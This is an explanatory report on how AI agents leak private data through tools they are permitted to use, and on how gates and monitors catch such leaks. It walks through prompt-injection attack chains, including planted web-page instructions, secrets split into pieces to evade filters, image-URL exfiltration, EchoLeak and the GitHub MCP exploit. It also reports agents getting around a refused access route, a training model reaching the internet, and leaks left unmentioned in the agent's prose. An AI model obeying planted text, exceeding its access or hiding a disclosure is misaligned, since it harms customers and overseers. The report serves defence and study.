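# How AI agents leak data through permitted tools, and how monitors report harm to human operators

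## What is an AI agent permitted to do, and who answers for it?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. A plain chatbot only produces text, so it can draft an email, but an agent with an email tool can also send it. Companies now connect agents to mailboxes, customer databases, source code and the open web, and much of the data there is private.

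An agent that can read private material and send messages may send that material to the wrong person. For example, it could open a patient's medical history and email it to a stranger, with permission both to read the file and to use the email tool. This is a permitted-tool leak, which occurs when an agent uses a tool it has permission to use and sensitive data reaches someone who should not have it. Ordinary access controls don't catch the leak because the agent was allowed to read the data and use the tool.

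### One pass through the loop

Suppose an online shop runs an agent for its support staff, and an employee tells it to ask the courier where order 4417 is. The employee is the user, the person who gives the agent its task. The shop is the operator, the organisation (staff included) that runs the agent and answers for what it does.

The model acts on its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment. Here the context contains the shop's standing instructions, the employee's request, and a short description of each tool and the arguments it accepts. The model then produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run an operation, made of a tool name and arguments. The name might be `get_order` and the only argument the number 4417. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification of a common standard for connecting models to outside services, gives a sample call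 with the name `get_weather` and the argument New York, which returns a line of text about temperature and clouds.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in its guide *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software around the model reads the model's tool call, runs the database query and collects the output. It then sends the model the earlier context plus the call and its result, and the model uses all of this to choose its next step.

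The result for order 4417 is a customer record with the customer's name, delivery address and phone number, the items, and an internal note that the customer has disputed two card payments. On the second pass, the model calls `send_email` with the courier's address, a subject line and a body, and the software sends the email. On the third pass, the model calls no tool and writes "I've asked the courier", and the loop ends.

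Real jobs often take several turns. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent asked to fix the failing tests in one file. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again, and reports success in plain text. That takes four turns, and a bigger job can chain dozens of calls. Some tools run on the model provider's servers, where, as Anthropic explains, several web searches may happen before the operator's software receives any response. A check in the operator's code usually comes too late for these tools.

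Meanwhile, the employee in the shop has seen only one sentence. The body of the email is in a tool call, and Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Claws in Plain Sight* that many interfaces show only the final response or a rough summary of the action. A user may therefore never see the values the agent sent.

### What a permission covers

The obvious place to control an agent is between the model's request and the software's execution of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, applies three kinds of rule there. An allow rule lets a tool run without manual approval, an ask rule asks a person to approve the call, and a deny rule blocks it. The software checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and stops at the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Anthropic stresses that the program, not the model, enforces these rules. Written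 instructions influence what the model attempts but don't change what the program allows.

The shop can allow its agent to call `get_order` and `send_email`, but those permissions don't restrict what the agent writes in the body of the email. The employee wanted the email to contain the order number and the delivery address. If the agent pastes in the whole record, including card disputes, that is still a well-formed call to the same tool, with the same recipient, so the same permission allows it.

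Dong and colleagues describe this as a gap between access and authorisation. Conventional permissions determine whether an agent may call a tool, but not which pieces of the context may go into which argument, for what purpose, or to whom. A customer's occupation might be fine to use for routing a support request but off limits for a marketing service, and a postal address belongs in a delivery request but not in a question about a faulty product. A call can match the tool's required format and still include information that nobody authorised the agent to share.

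Narrower rules would help the shop up to a point. Claude Code's rules can name a single command or web domain, and its deny and ask rules can match the exact value of some arguments. A shop with a comparable system could restrict email to the courier's domain, which would prevent many bad outcomes. But the agent could still disclose the card disputes, because the courier is supposed to receive the email, just without that line.

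Narrow rules are also brittle. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to confine curl, a program that fetches web addresses, to GitHub. The rule fails if the command puts an option before the web address, uses a different protocol, goes through a redirect, or keeps the web address in a variable. Restricting the agent's dedicated web tool to approved domains doesn't help either if the agent can still run curl from the command line. When the restriction must hold, Anthropic advises using a sandbox, which limits network access whatever the text of the command. A sandbox is much firmer, but it still controls only where data may go, and nothing in the tool call records that the customer gave their address only for delivery.

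A person could supply the missing judgement. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that someone always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications show users the inputs first, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration" (data leaving without authorisation). It requires neither. Someone who has to read forty emails a day before the agent may send them saves little work and is tempted to stop reading. Claude Code's prompt for a shell command offers "Yes, and don't ask again", which turns one approval into a standing rule for later sessions on the same project.

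### Sinks, and text from strangers

A sink is a place where data leaves the agent's trusted surroundings. Email is the most obvious example. A web request is also a sink, even when it seems only to read a page, because the requested address can contain data that the site's owner then receives. Lecture slides from UT Austin also list the command shell, files, code-hosting services and cloud services as sinks.

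OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a scheme from older security engineering, in which an attacker needs both a way to influence the system (the source) and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong setting (the sink). For an agent, a source can be anything it reads that an outsider can write. According to the Texas slides, an accident can take the attacker's place, so an out-of-date file can also be a source.

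Attackers usually exploit a source through prompt injection. They plant text in material the agent reads, and the model takes it for an instruction. Suppose the courier's reply ends with a request for any AI assistant to send back the customer's full record for verification. The employee didn't write that line and may never see it. The agent's mail tool returns it with the rest of the reply, so it enters the model's context alongside the employee's request. Dong and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from the direct form, in which the attacker types the text to the model.

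Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silent Egress* that capable models fall for this because of what they call context flattening. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page all end up in one sequence, and the model has only a limited ability to prioritize one over another. Some of that text enters without anyone asking for it, because many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any link that comes up in conversation, including the page's title and hidden description.

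Developers can train models to put instructions ahead of data, or mark which text is data, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that these methods impose the distinction on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". OpenAI reports that newer models are less vulnerable to crude planted commands, and that the model refuses in most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows of. Both claims can be true, because a model can refuse most planted instructions without being able to tell them reliably from real ones. OpenAI itself concludes that designers should limit the damage from attacks that succeed.

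### The confused deputy

The NCSC suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The term "confused deputy" is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler write to it because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

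Every check had passed. Hardy thought the problem was that the compiler held authority from two parties, the user who ran it and the staff who licensed it, and couldn't specify which authority it was using for a given write. Forbidding the billing file's name wouldn't have helped for long, because the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare tried a system call that let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a token for the debugging file, but a user with no right to the billing file can't supply a token for it.

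A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its legitimate authority. The stranger who added the line to the courier's email isn't allowed to read order records, but the shop's agent is, so the stranger uses the agent's authority by asking it to read them. Lan and colleagues see one difference from the older cases, where the doubt was over whose authority the program was exercising. With an agent, the doubt is over what the user meant, since the model can't reliably separate a request to read an email from requests inside the email. Hardy's solution is also harder to apply to an agent. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in separate steps, so each step could have its own token, but a model composes the body of an email from its whole context at once.

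The shop's data can also leak without an attacker. If the model pastes in the full record as seemingly helpful context, the courier still learns about the card disputes.

### Who answers for it

The shop is responsible because it chose the tools, wrote the rules and connected the database. The model can't notify the customer or change its own permissions, and the employee asked for something harmless. How a court would divide liability between the shop, its software supplier and the model's developer is a separate matter. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. A sensible employer expects some customers to deceive that worker, so it caps refunds and has other systems flag suspicious messages.

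OpenAI has recently been in the employer's position. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* reported in October 2026 that the company had told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity involving its agents, and that its review of the records was reportedly costing more than $500,000 a day. In one incident, an agent was assigned to summarise public data on medical spending. When it was refused access to an Australian Medicare website by one route, it tried another. Unlike a leak through permitted tools, this was unauthorised access, but the operator had the same duties to find out what happened and tell the people affected.

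### Gates and monitors

A gate is a check that runs before an action and can block it. Deny rules, confirmation prompts and hooks are all gates. A hook is the operator's own code, which can inspect a tool call and stop it. When information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, ChatGPT's gate either shows the user that information and asks for consent, or blocks the transmission.

A monitor is a program or model, separate from the agent, that judges the agent's actions and reports suspected harm. An alert is a report sent to a person for review. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an alert from September 2026. A model in training had used a configuration mistake to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a member of staff began reviewing the alert three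 minutes later. The monitor hadn't prevented the access, but its alert gave people the chance to step in while the training run was still going.

Either device may use a language model. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, and it is a gate because it acts before the tool runs. Operators tend to want both gates and monitors, because an overcautious gate stops legitimate work and a monitor may raise its alert after the email has gone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection in which, if one fails, others help to prevent harm, limit its consequences or alert staff. The company now monitors all its internal deployments that use tools.

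Three numbers measure a monitor's mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The false negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are actually harmful.

People often confuse a monitor's false positive rate with its precision, and the difference can be very large. Suppose a monitor reviews 10,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones. With a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%, it flags 100 of the harmless actions and 9 of the harmful ones. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, is 9 out of 109, or about 8%. The monitor correctly clears 99% of harmless actions, but more than nine in ten of its alerts are false alarms because harmful actions are rare.

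Operators can choose whether to tolerate more false alarms or more misses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI tunes its first round of screening to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms, and passes the results to slower, more careful reviewers. To look for misses, the company also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the first round cleared. That sample matters because a miss produces no alert to examine.

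Chetan Arora, a software security specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitors are particularly likely to miss four kinds of behaviour, including an agent's use of an authorised tool for an unintended purpose. He also said that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". In the shop, nobody had written a rule against sending card disputes to couriers. This report therefore explains how data gets out by routes that the permissions allow, and how the people who answer for the agent find out.

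## How can a permitted tool call be a leak?

When the shop's agent pasted a customer's card disputes into its email to the courier, it broke none of the shop's rules. Most people, including the customer, would still call that email a leak. They would question whether the agent had the authority to send that fact to that company, which its permissions don't cover.

Office workers usually distinguish between access to information and authority to share it without much thought. A payroll clerk can look up every salary in the firm. She may send an employee's salary to the tax office but may not disclose it to that employee's landlord. Her employer seldom writes this down because most clerks already know it. Software meant to stop an agent from leaking data needs the distinction made explicit, and a 2004 theory of privacy offers one way to do this.

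### Privacy as appropriate flow

The theory is called contextual integrity. Helen Nissenbaum (2004) proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to deal with public surveillance, such as closed-circuit television, because she thought the prominent theories of privacy did not deal with it satisfactorily. She argued that gathering information and passing it on should both suit the setting and follow its norms. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not their salary.

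In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. She has no general preference for stopping that flow. A customer who orders a parcel loses no privacy when the courier gets the delivery address, because people expect couriers to know where parcels go. She dislikes talk of trading privacy for usefulness because she thinks it usually assumes that privacy means secrecy.

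A flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of its social context, such as health care, education or the workplace. Some of these norms are laws and others are only customs. Building owners expect tenants to give details of their finances, but people don't ask their colleagues what they earn. For Nissenbaum, a full description of such a norm specifies five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. Consent is the most familiar condition, and others include confidentiality, legal compulsion, sale and a judge's warrant.

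One of Nissenbaum's examples comes from HIPAA, the American law on health records. A covered body, such as a hospital, can disclose a patient's psychotherapy notes to the patient only if the patient's psychiatrist has approved. The hospital is the sender, the patient is both recipient and subject, the notes are the type of information, and the psychiatrist's approval is the condition. Nissenbaum treats the subject's control as one possible condition among many. The rule will seem odd to anyone who thinks of privacy as control over one's own data, because it can keep the notes from the person they describe.

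She wants all five values because a description that omits one is ambiguous. She argues that defenders of street cameras leave out a changed condition when they point out that any passer-by could see the same people. People can see a passer-by who looks at them, but not whoever is watching through the camera. The shop's permissions likewise leave out the type of information and the condition on which the customer supplied it.

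Somebody also has to decide what the norms are. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of established ones, then tests a new practice against the interests of the people it affects, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. She concedes that critics may call the presumption naive, since established practice often suits the powerful. Many of an agent's flows are also too new to have a norm. For example, there is no custom about what a shop's assistant may copy from its memory into a supplier's form. For practices without a useful precedent, Nissenbaum suggests describing the flow using the five values and then going straight to interests and purposes. That is sensible advice for a person with time to deliberate, but an agent may make dozens of calls in one job, so the operator has to do most of this thinking beforehand.

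The five values also don't separately specify what the recipient will do with the data. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on a formal version of the theory, urged her to add a value for use because American privacy rules for health and finance mention it so often. By 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". The case for adding it seems strong for agents, since an agent may use the same record for several jobs.

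### A test for one argument

Dong and colleagues, who use Nissenbaum's five values to explain contextual privacy, do give purpose a place of its own. They reduce the question to a test on a single field of a tool call:

```
violation(d, s, p, r, f) =
    present(d, context)  and  generated(d, f)  and  not allow(s, d, p, r, f)
```

Here, d is a datum. The first condition holds when d is in the model's context, and the second holds when the model has put d into the argument field f. The function `allow` returns the operator's ruling on a combination of five things, and the call is a violation if that ruling is no.

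Suppose the shop offers payment by instalments. A customer asked the support desk for smaller payments and gave her income bracket, £20,000 to £30,000, to show that she needed them. Months later, an employee in another team tells the agent to add her to a garden furniture campaign. The agent looks up her record, which includes the old support case, and calls a tool that belongs to an outside marketing company. The tool accepts a name, an email address and a free-text field called `notes`. The model writes "Prefers instalments, income £20,000–£30,000" in the notes field.

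| Variable | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| s | where the datum came from | the old support case |
| d | the datum | the customer's income bracket |
| p | the declared purpose of the call | marketing |
| r | the recipient | the outside marketing company |
| f | the argument field | `notes` |

The bracket was in the context and the model copied it into the field, so the first two conditions hold. The shop keeps income details only for support work, so `allow` is false and the call is a violation. The marketing company's software will still accept the call because `notes` takes any text.

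Changing one value at a time shows what each one does. If the customer had given the same bracket in a marketing survey and agreed to its use for offers, s would be different and the shop could allow the call, even though the words in the field were identical. If d were her email address, the call would be fine, because a campaign needs one. If the purpose were a payment plan that the same outside company also administers, the company might need the bracket. If r were the shop's own support desk, the data would stay with the people who collected it. The field can matter too, since the shop might permit the bracket in a field that only an affordability check reads but forbid it in notes that every salesperson can open.

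This version keeps most of Nissenbaum's values, though they match only loosely. The recipient is r, and the type of information and its subject are properties of d. The sender is omitted because it is always the operator's agent. Her transmission principle is split between s and p, which record how the data arrived and what it is for. The field is an engineer's addition. It is useful because a single call can be fine in four of its fields and leak data in the fifth.

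The formula doesn't help anyone decide what `allow` should permit. Dong and colleagues take that from a trusted policy and specifically exclude the model's own explanation of why the data was necessary. In practice, the operator has to write the policy. The test does specify what a complete policy would have to contain, which is much more than a list of allowed tools.

The paper also notes that a model can violate the policy without copying anything, for example by writing "budget customer" when the policy forbids the income bracket and everything derived from it. It also distinguishes a violation in the arguments from a disclosure. The data leaves only if the software around the model runs the call, so a gate could still stop it.

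### A memo that asks for too much

Dong and colleagues then examined how often models produce such violations when a document in the context pushes them to. The nominal task was to draft material for a product offer as part of an invented launch review. Each session gave the model an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and the experiment's policy prohibited the model from including any of these details in its output.

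The pressure came from a memo, which stands for any working document an attacker could influence. The memo only claimed that the job required more data than it did, whereas many planted instructions try to divert the model to another job or tool. The pressure had six levels. The first had no memo, just empty slots for the profile. The second asked for age information, preferably as a bracket. The third listed the profile fields as required, the fourth made leaving them out a reason to block the launch, and the fifth added warnings about audit and rejection. In the sixth, a supposed compliance lead overrode any instruction to omit them.

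The experiment used four levels of privacy policy. At the weakest level, the model saw no rule, although the experimenters still counted the four values as prohibited. The second level had a general rule to minimise data. The third named the four attributes and prohibited sending them without authorisation. The strictest also tied authorisation to the declared purpose and destination, and ranked the policy above memos and claims of authority.

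Five model configurations each ran the same 24 sessions, one for each combination of six pressure levels and four policies. A session counted as a leak if a tool call's arguments contained an exact copy of at least one protected value. Of the 120 sessions, 60 leaked. In the table, each cell for a single model shows the number of leaks out of six sessions.

| Model | No visible rule | Minimise data | Four fields prohibited | Purpose and destination rule | Total |
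|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 18 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 of 24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 of 24 |
| All five | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 60 of 120 |

The fall from 66.7% to 26.7% is encouraging, but the 66.7% isn't really a measure of disobedience. In those sessions, the model had a form with blanks, the data to fill them, and no visible rule against doing so. Copying the data was still overeager, and a real customer would mind. A fairer figure is 44.4%, since the model leaked data in 40 of the 90 sessions where it could read a restriction. When models leaked, they usually leaked most of the profile. The 60 sessions with leaks contained 195 copied values, an average of 3.25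 out of four.

The pooled rate also hides large differences in how the models responded. Both DeepSeek models leaked every time without a rule and never under the strictest one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in four of six sessions under each of those conditions, so the experiment detected no benefit from the strictest wording for that model on this task. An operator who switches models has to retest a privacy instruction, even if it worked on the previous model.

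These results don't reliably rank the models. Each cell has only six sessions, so a single session moves the rate by almost 17 percentage points. Claude Haiku's low total is especially doubtful because the experimenters' software recovered arguments from only 14 of its 24 responses. The scoring covered only recovered arguments, so the other ten responses could not count as leaks. The published rate of 20.8% is five leaks in 24 responses, but five in the 14 scored would be 36%. Across the other four models combined, the software failed to recover arguments from only one response.

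Dong and colleagues acknowledge the remaining limits. They invented the profiles and used a single task, with one session for each combination of model, pressure and policy. Their 95% intervals for the weakest and strictest policies (48.8–80.8% and 14.2–44.4%) don't overlap, but the intervals don't account for variation across other prompts or profiles. The paper reports results by policy but not by pressure, so a reader can't tell whether the compliance lead had more effect than the empty slots. The model received the task, policy, profile and memo as one labelled block of text, and a local program captured the tool call it wrote in reply, so nothing left the laboratory. The experiment shows that models will write tool calls with forbidden arguments in this setting, but it can't show how often deployed agents send them.

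A smaller experiment tested for the subtler kind of violation, in which protected data influences the output without appearing in it. The two DeepSeek models received profiles that differed only in income ($75,000, $175,000 or $275,000), along with a rule against using income. If income had influenced the result, the product tier in the arguments should have varied with it, but all 60 calls had the standard tier.

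Checking that result for hidden influence requires a baseline of repeated calls with the same income. The arguments differed in all 120 pairs of such calls, mostly in free wording, so it means little that they also differed in 58 of the 60 comparisons between calls with different incomes. When the policy did permit a mapping from income to tier, both models followed it in all 15 of their calls, so the method could have detected an effect. The finding is still narrow because it covers only two models, a few fields and one way of writing the rule. Nissenbaum worries about the general problem that people can infer new facts from data they hold legitimately, and that norms for the original data may not be enough to govern what they infer.

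### Leaks without an admission

Dong and colleagues checked whether models that broke a rule mentioned it, looking for three patterns of wording in the responses. The first was talk of authority and requirements with no acknowledgement of a conflict. The second was a mention of the prohibition together with hesitation, necessity or an exception. The third was a mention of the prohibition together with an explicit exception.

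The two DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions and never produced the second or third pattern, so a monitor that searched their prose for an admission would have missed all of those leaks. The same monitor would have flagged ten of Claude Haiku's 24 responses for containing the second pattern, but Haiku had only five recorded leaks, so at least half of the flagged responses involved no recorded leak.

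Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes closest to a counterexample, since it leaked most and also wrote about exceptions most often. Dong and colleagues treat this as a difference in style, and their totals for each model don't show whether the exceptions came in the same sessions as the leaks. They also found the exceptions using exploratory word patterns that nobody had validated as a detector. A stronger prose detector might do better on Claude, but the DeepSeek models stated no exceptions for it to find. The leaked values were visible in the tool calls' arguments, so Dong and colleagues want to check the arguments before the tool runs, and have built a prototype gate that does this.

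### Where the data can go

Checking a tool call's arguments for leaks requires knowing who will receive them. An email call includes the recipient's address, but the recipient is much harder to identify for other destinations.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which lists this kind of leak as AML.T0086, *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. MITRE's entry describes an attacker using an agent's tool that can write, with sensitive data encoded in the tool's input parameters. The call sends the data to an inbox, document or server the attacker controls, as part of an action that seems legitimate. For example, the action may be sending an email, creating or editing a document, updating a customer record, or generating an image or video. The tool may be a legitimate one triggered by a planted instruction, or it may itself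 be malicious. A poisoned tool can also change the inputs and destination of a legitimate tool that the victim is using normally.

MITRE added the technique in September 2025 and now gives it the maturity label "Realized". Every version in the definition involves an adversary, so AML.T0086 doesn't cover the shop's overlong email to the courier, although that email fails the `allow` test just as clearly. The catalogue describes the routes data can take well, but it is a poor guide to how often data leaks.

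**Messages.** Email and chat are the simplest sinks, and they can carry a lot of data. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a test agent with access to customer data in Salesforce, a system for sales records. The agent followed a planted instruction, fetched the records with one of its tools, and sent them to the attacker's inbox. A gate could have flagged the unfamiliar address.

**Web addresses.** An agent that fetches a page can send data in the address, usually after a question mark. *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on programming agents, found one agent that could fetch pages without the user's approval, even though its context included the contents of open files by default. The test on arguments treats the web address like any other field, and r is the owner of the site. Operators may still think of such a tool as one that only reads, and MITRE's phrase about tools that can write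 could encourage that view.

A more obscure variant uses the name lookup that a program normally makes before it contacts a site. McHugh (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* that an attacker can have data encoded in the name. These lookups pass through many controls that block ordinary web traffic.

When an agent adds a paragraph to a shared document, the call may contain only the document's identifier and the new text. The document's sharing settings determine who can read that text, and they can change later. A note that was safe on Monday, when only three colleagues had access, becomes a leak on Thursday if somebody shares the file with a supplier, even though the agent's tool call is the same in both cases. A gate would have to look up the current readers and guess who the future ones will be.

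A programming agent can leak data through a commit, which is a saved change to a store of source code. Agents make commits as part of their normal work, and they can include a password or a customer's record with the code, perhaps as test data. Anyone can read a commit in a public store, and deleting the line later doesn't remove it from the history. Sites that host code also have comment threads and places to post snippets. McHugh lists GitHub's issues, pull requests (proposed changes to code) and snippets among the channels that attackers use, and cites a case in which the contents of private emails ended up in a public comment.

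**Automatically loaded images.** Data can leave without a tool call. MITRE's *LLM Response Rendering*, number AML.T0077 in the same catalogue, describes a model that includes an image in its reply, with private data in the image's web address. To display the image, the user's chat program requests it from the attacker's server, which sends the server the address and the data in it. The user doesn't have to click anything and sees at most a picture. McHugh also mentions a variant in which the reply contains a link that sends the data when the user clicks it.

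A gate that inspects only tool calls can't catch an image of this kind, because there is no argument to inspect. To apply Dong and colleagues' test, the operator has to count the reply as a field and the image's host as a recipient. Watching the agent's network traffic may also miss the leak, because the user's own program requests the image, so the request may never appear in the agent's logs. Lan and colleagues still have good reason to judge leaks by that traffic, since a check of the model's visible text misses whatever goes out in tool calls.

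## How do outsiders make an agent send data out?

An outsider who can't log in to the shop's systems or call its tools can still write text that the shop's agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a comment on a public project. The line in the courier's reply that requested the customer's full record was an attempt of this kind. Such a line causes a leak only if it gets into the model's context, the model treats it as an instruction, and a tool the agent is permitted to use then carries the data somewhere the outsider can read it.

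### From a planted line to a leak

Lan and colleagues trace this chain from a routine request to summarise a web page. Suppose an employee at the shop gives the agent a link to a supplier's page and asks for a summary.

1. The software around the model fetches the page and puts its title, hidden description and text into the context, alongside the employee's request. Customer records from earlier in the session may already be there.
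2. Somewhere on that page, the outsider has written an instruction for the agent. It presents sending data as a routine part of the job, such as a check to run before the summary.
3. The model takes the instruction as part of its task and calls its web tool, with a private value written into the address.
4. The software runs the call because the agent has permission to fetch pages. The outsider's server receives the request and records the address.
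5. The model writes its summary, and the employee reads an accurate account of the supplier's page.

The outsider doesn't need to know the agent's standing instructions or anything about the employee, and may not need to own the page. Lan and colleagues point out that an outsider can get hostile text onto a respectable site through an advertising network or comment section. They also mention lookalike domains and manipulated search results.

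A capable model may send out customer data when a web page contains a request for it, partly because of the context flattening described earlier. The wording of the planted text also matters. Developers train models to refuse openly harmful requests, but an outsider can present the harmful act as a step in a legitimate job. Lan and colleagues suspect that models that follow instructions better may be more exposed for that reason.

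### How often a small model complied

Lan and colleagues built the whole chain on their own machines, with one server that produced hostile pages and another that collected whatever the agent sent. The user always sent the same request for a summary, and the secret was already in the model's context. The experimenters hid an instruction in the page's title, description, body or the text of a link. The instruction was to send the secret either whole or in four pieces, and the agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. The experimenters ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

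At least one request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1% (the paper's summary gives 0.89). No requests reached it in 120 further runs with harmless pages, so the planted text caused the requests. Where the text was hidden made little difference when the model had to send the secret whole. Even the least effective place, the hidden description, worked in 29 of every 30 runs.

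In 95% of the 423 successful attacks, the assistant's final answer looked harmless. A person or an automated check reviewing only the final answers would have missed about 400 of the attacks.

The 88.1% rate doesn't carry over to frontier models, the most capable ones that companies sell. The agent ran on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. Its standing instructions described only the format of tool calls. Lan and colleagues call the setup favourable to the attacker, but they also call their rates a lower bound because the attack instructions were plain and undisguised. Both points are fair. The setup could have raised the rates and the lack of disguise could have lowered them, so the experiment can't settle how a better-defended commercial agent would respond.

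*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models with a related attack in which the planted text is a tool's description. The attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22 of 100 cases and against GPT-5.1 in 67% to 85%, depending on the data the attacker wanted. These figures come from different setups and a different kind of planted text, so they don't show how often an attack through a web page would succeed. They do suggest that the problem isn't limited to small models.

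### A secret in pieces

An operator could inspect the traffic instead of the answers. Many filters check each request separately for words such as "password", the format of a card number, or the long random strings typical of access keys. A whole key in a web address can trigger several of these checks at once.

In half of Lan and colleagues' runs, the planted instruction was designed to avoid that. It told the model to split the secret into pieces and send each one in its own request, numbered so that the attacker's server could join them. Each piece in their example has four characters, which could be part of a product code or the usage data that ordinary programs send to their developers. A filter that checks each request separately has no basis for blocking them.

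The paper measures exposure to such a filter with Leak@1, the share of runs in which sensitive data appears in the first outgoing request. Leak@1 was 96.7% when the model sent the secret whole and 26.3% when it sent it in pieces.

Some of that fall comes from attacks that simply failed. The published rates for each combination work out as follows.

| How the secret was to be sent | Runs | Runs in which a request reached the attacker | Runs that Leak@1 counted |
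|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 240 | 238 | 232 |
| In four pieces | 240 | 185 | 63 |

Among runs that sent anything, Leak@1 fell from about 97% to 34%, a relative drop of 65%. The drop is also hard to reconcile with the paper's definition, which counts a run if any fragment of the secret appears in the first request, so the first piece should usually have counted. The 73% is best taken as a rough guide.

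The weakness doesn't depend on the exact figure. If a filter inspects each request separately, a sender can keep every request below the filter's threshold and still send out the whole secret. To catch this, the filter would have to keep a record of the session and check the requests together. Splitting the secret also makes the attack harder, because the model has to keep track of the pieces over several calls. This small model often lost track, though a more capable one would presumably do better.

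### EchoLeak

Researchers have shown the same chain in commercial products. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their own email, files and chat history. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the security group Aim Labs extracted data from it with a single email. The victim only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question. The attack is called "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or follow a link.

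Anyone outside the company could send the email, but Copilot reads only material that seems relevant to a question. The researchers therefore wrote a long message that touched on many office topics, so that a question about any of them might lead Copilot to read it. Microsoft's classifier was supposed to catch planted instructions before they reached the model, but the email got past it because the text addressed the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Ravia concedes that such wording is hard to detect, since real emails are full of instructions to their recipients.

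The researchers sent the private data out in the web address of an image that loaded automatically. Microsoft had two defences against this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its replies, but it failed to recognise some ways of writing them. The page displaying the replies also loaded images only from approved domains, most of them Microsoft's own. One of those domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. The browser contacted Microsoft, which was allowed, and Microsoft's server then contacted the attacker's.

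The attack therefore used two permissions that had been granted for good reasons, Copilot's to read the employee's mail and files and the browser's to load images from Microsoft. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source leads the model to use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Ravia thinks an outsider's email should not be able to relate to inside data at all. That seems too strict for much office work, such as when the courier asks where a parcel should go and the shop wants its agent to look up the order.

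Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch that May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Ravia describes each step of the attack but doesn't identify which one Microsoft closed.

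In May 2026, Willison (2026) described the same image route in another Microsoft agent, which could send messages containing images from outside sites. Opening such a message could send data out. The data could include links that open files in OneDrive, Microsoft's storage service, without a sign-in, so a short web address might be enough to give away a whole document.

### The public issue and the private code

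GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offers a connector that lets agents work in a user's account through the Model Context Protocol. GitHub projects, called repositories, can be public or private. Anyone can post an issue, usually a bug report or a request, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates what can happen when one agent has access to both public and private repositories.

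The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories, then posted an issue on the public one that contained planted instructions. The account's owner asked Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it into a pull request on the public one. Anybody on the internet could then read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

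The agent had the owner's permissions, so it could read the private repositories and write to the public one. The owner might have wanted any of these calls on another day, but in sequence they published private data. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, much as they do with Claude Code's standing approvals.

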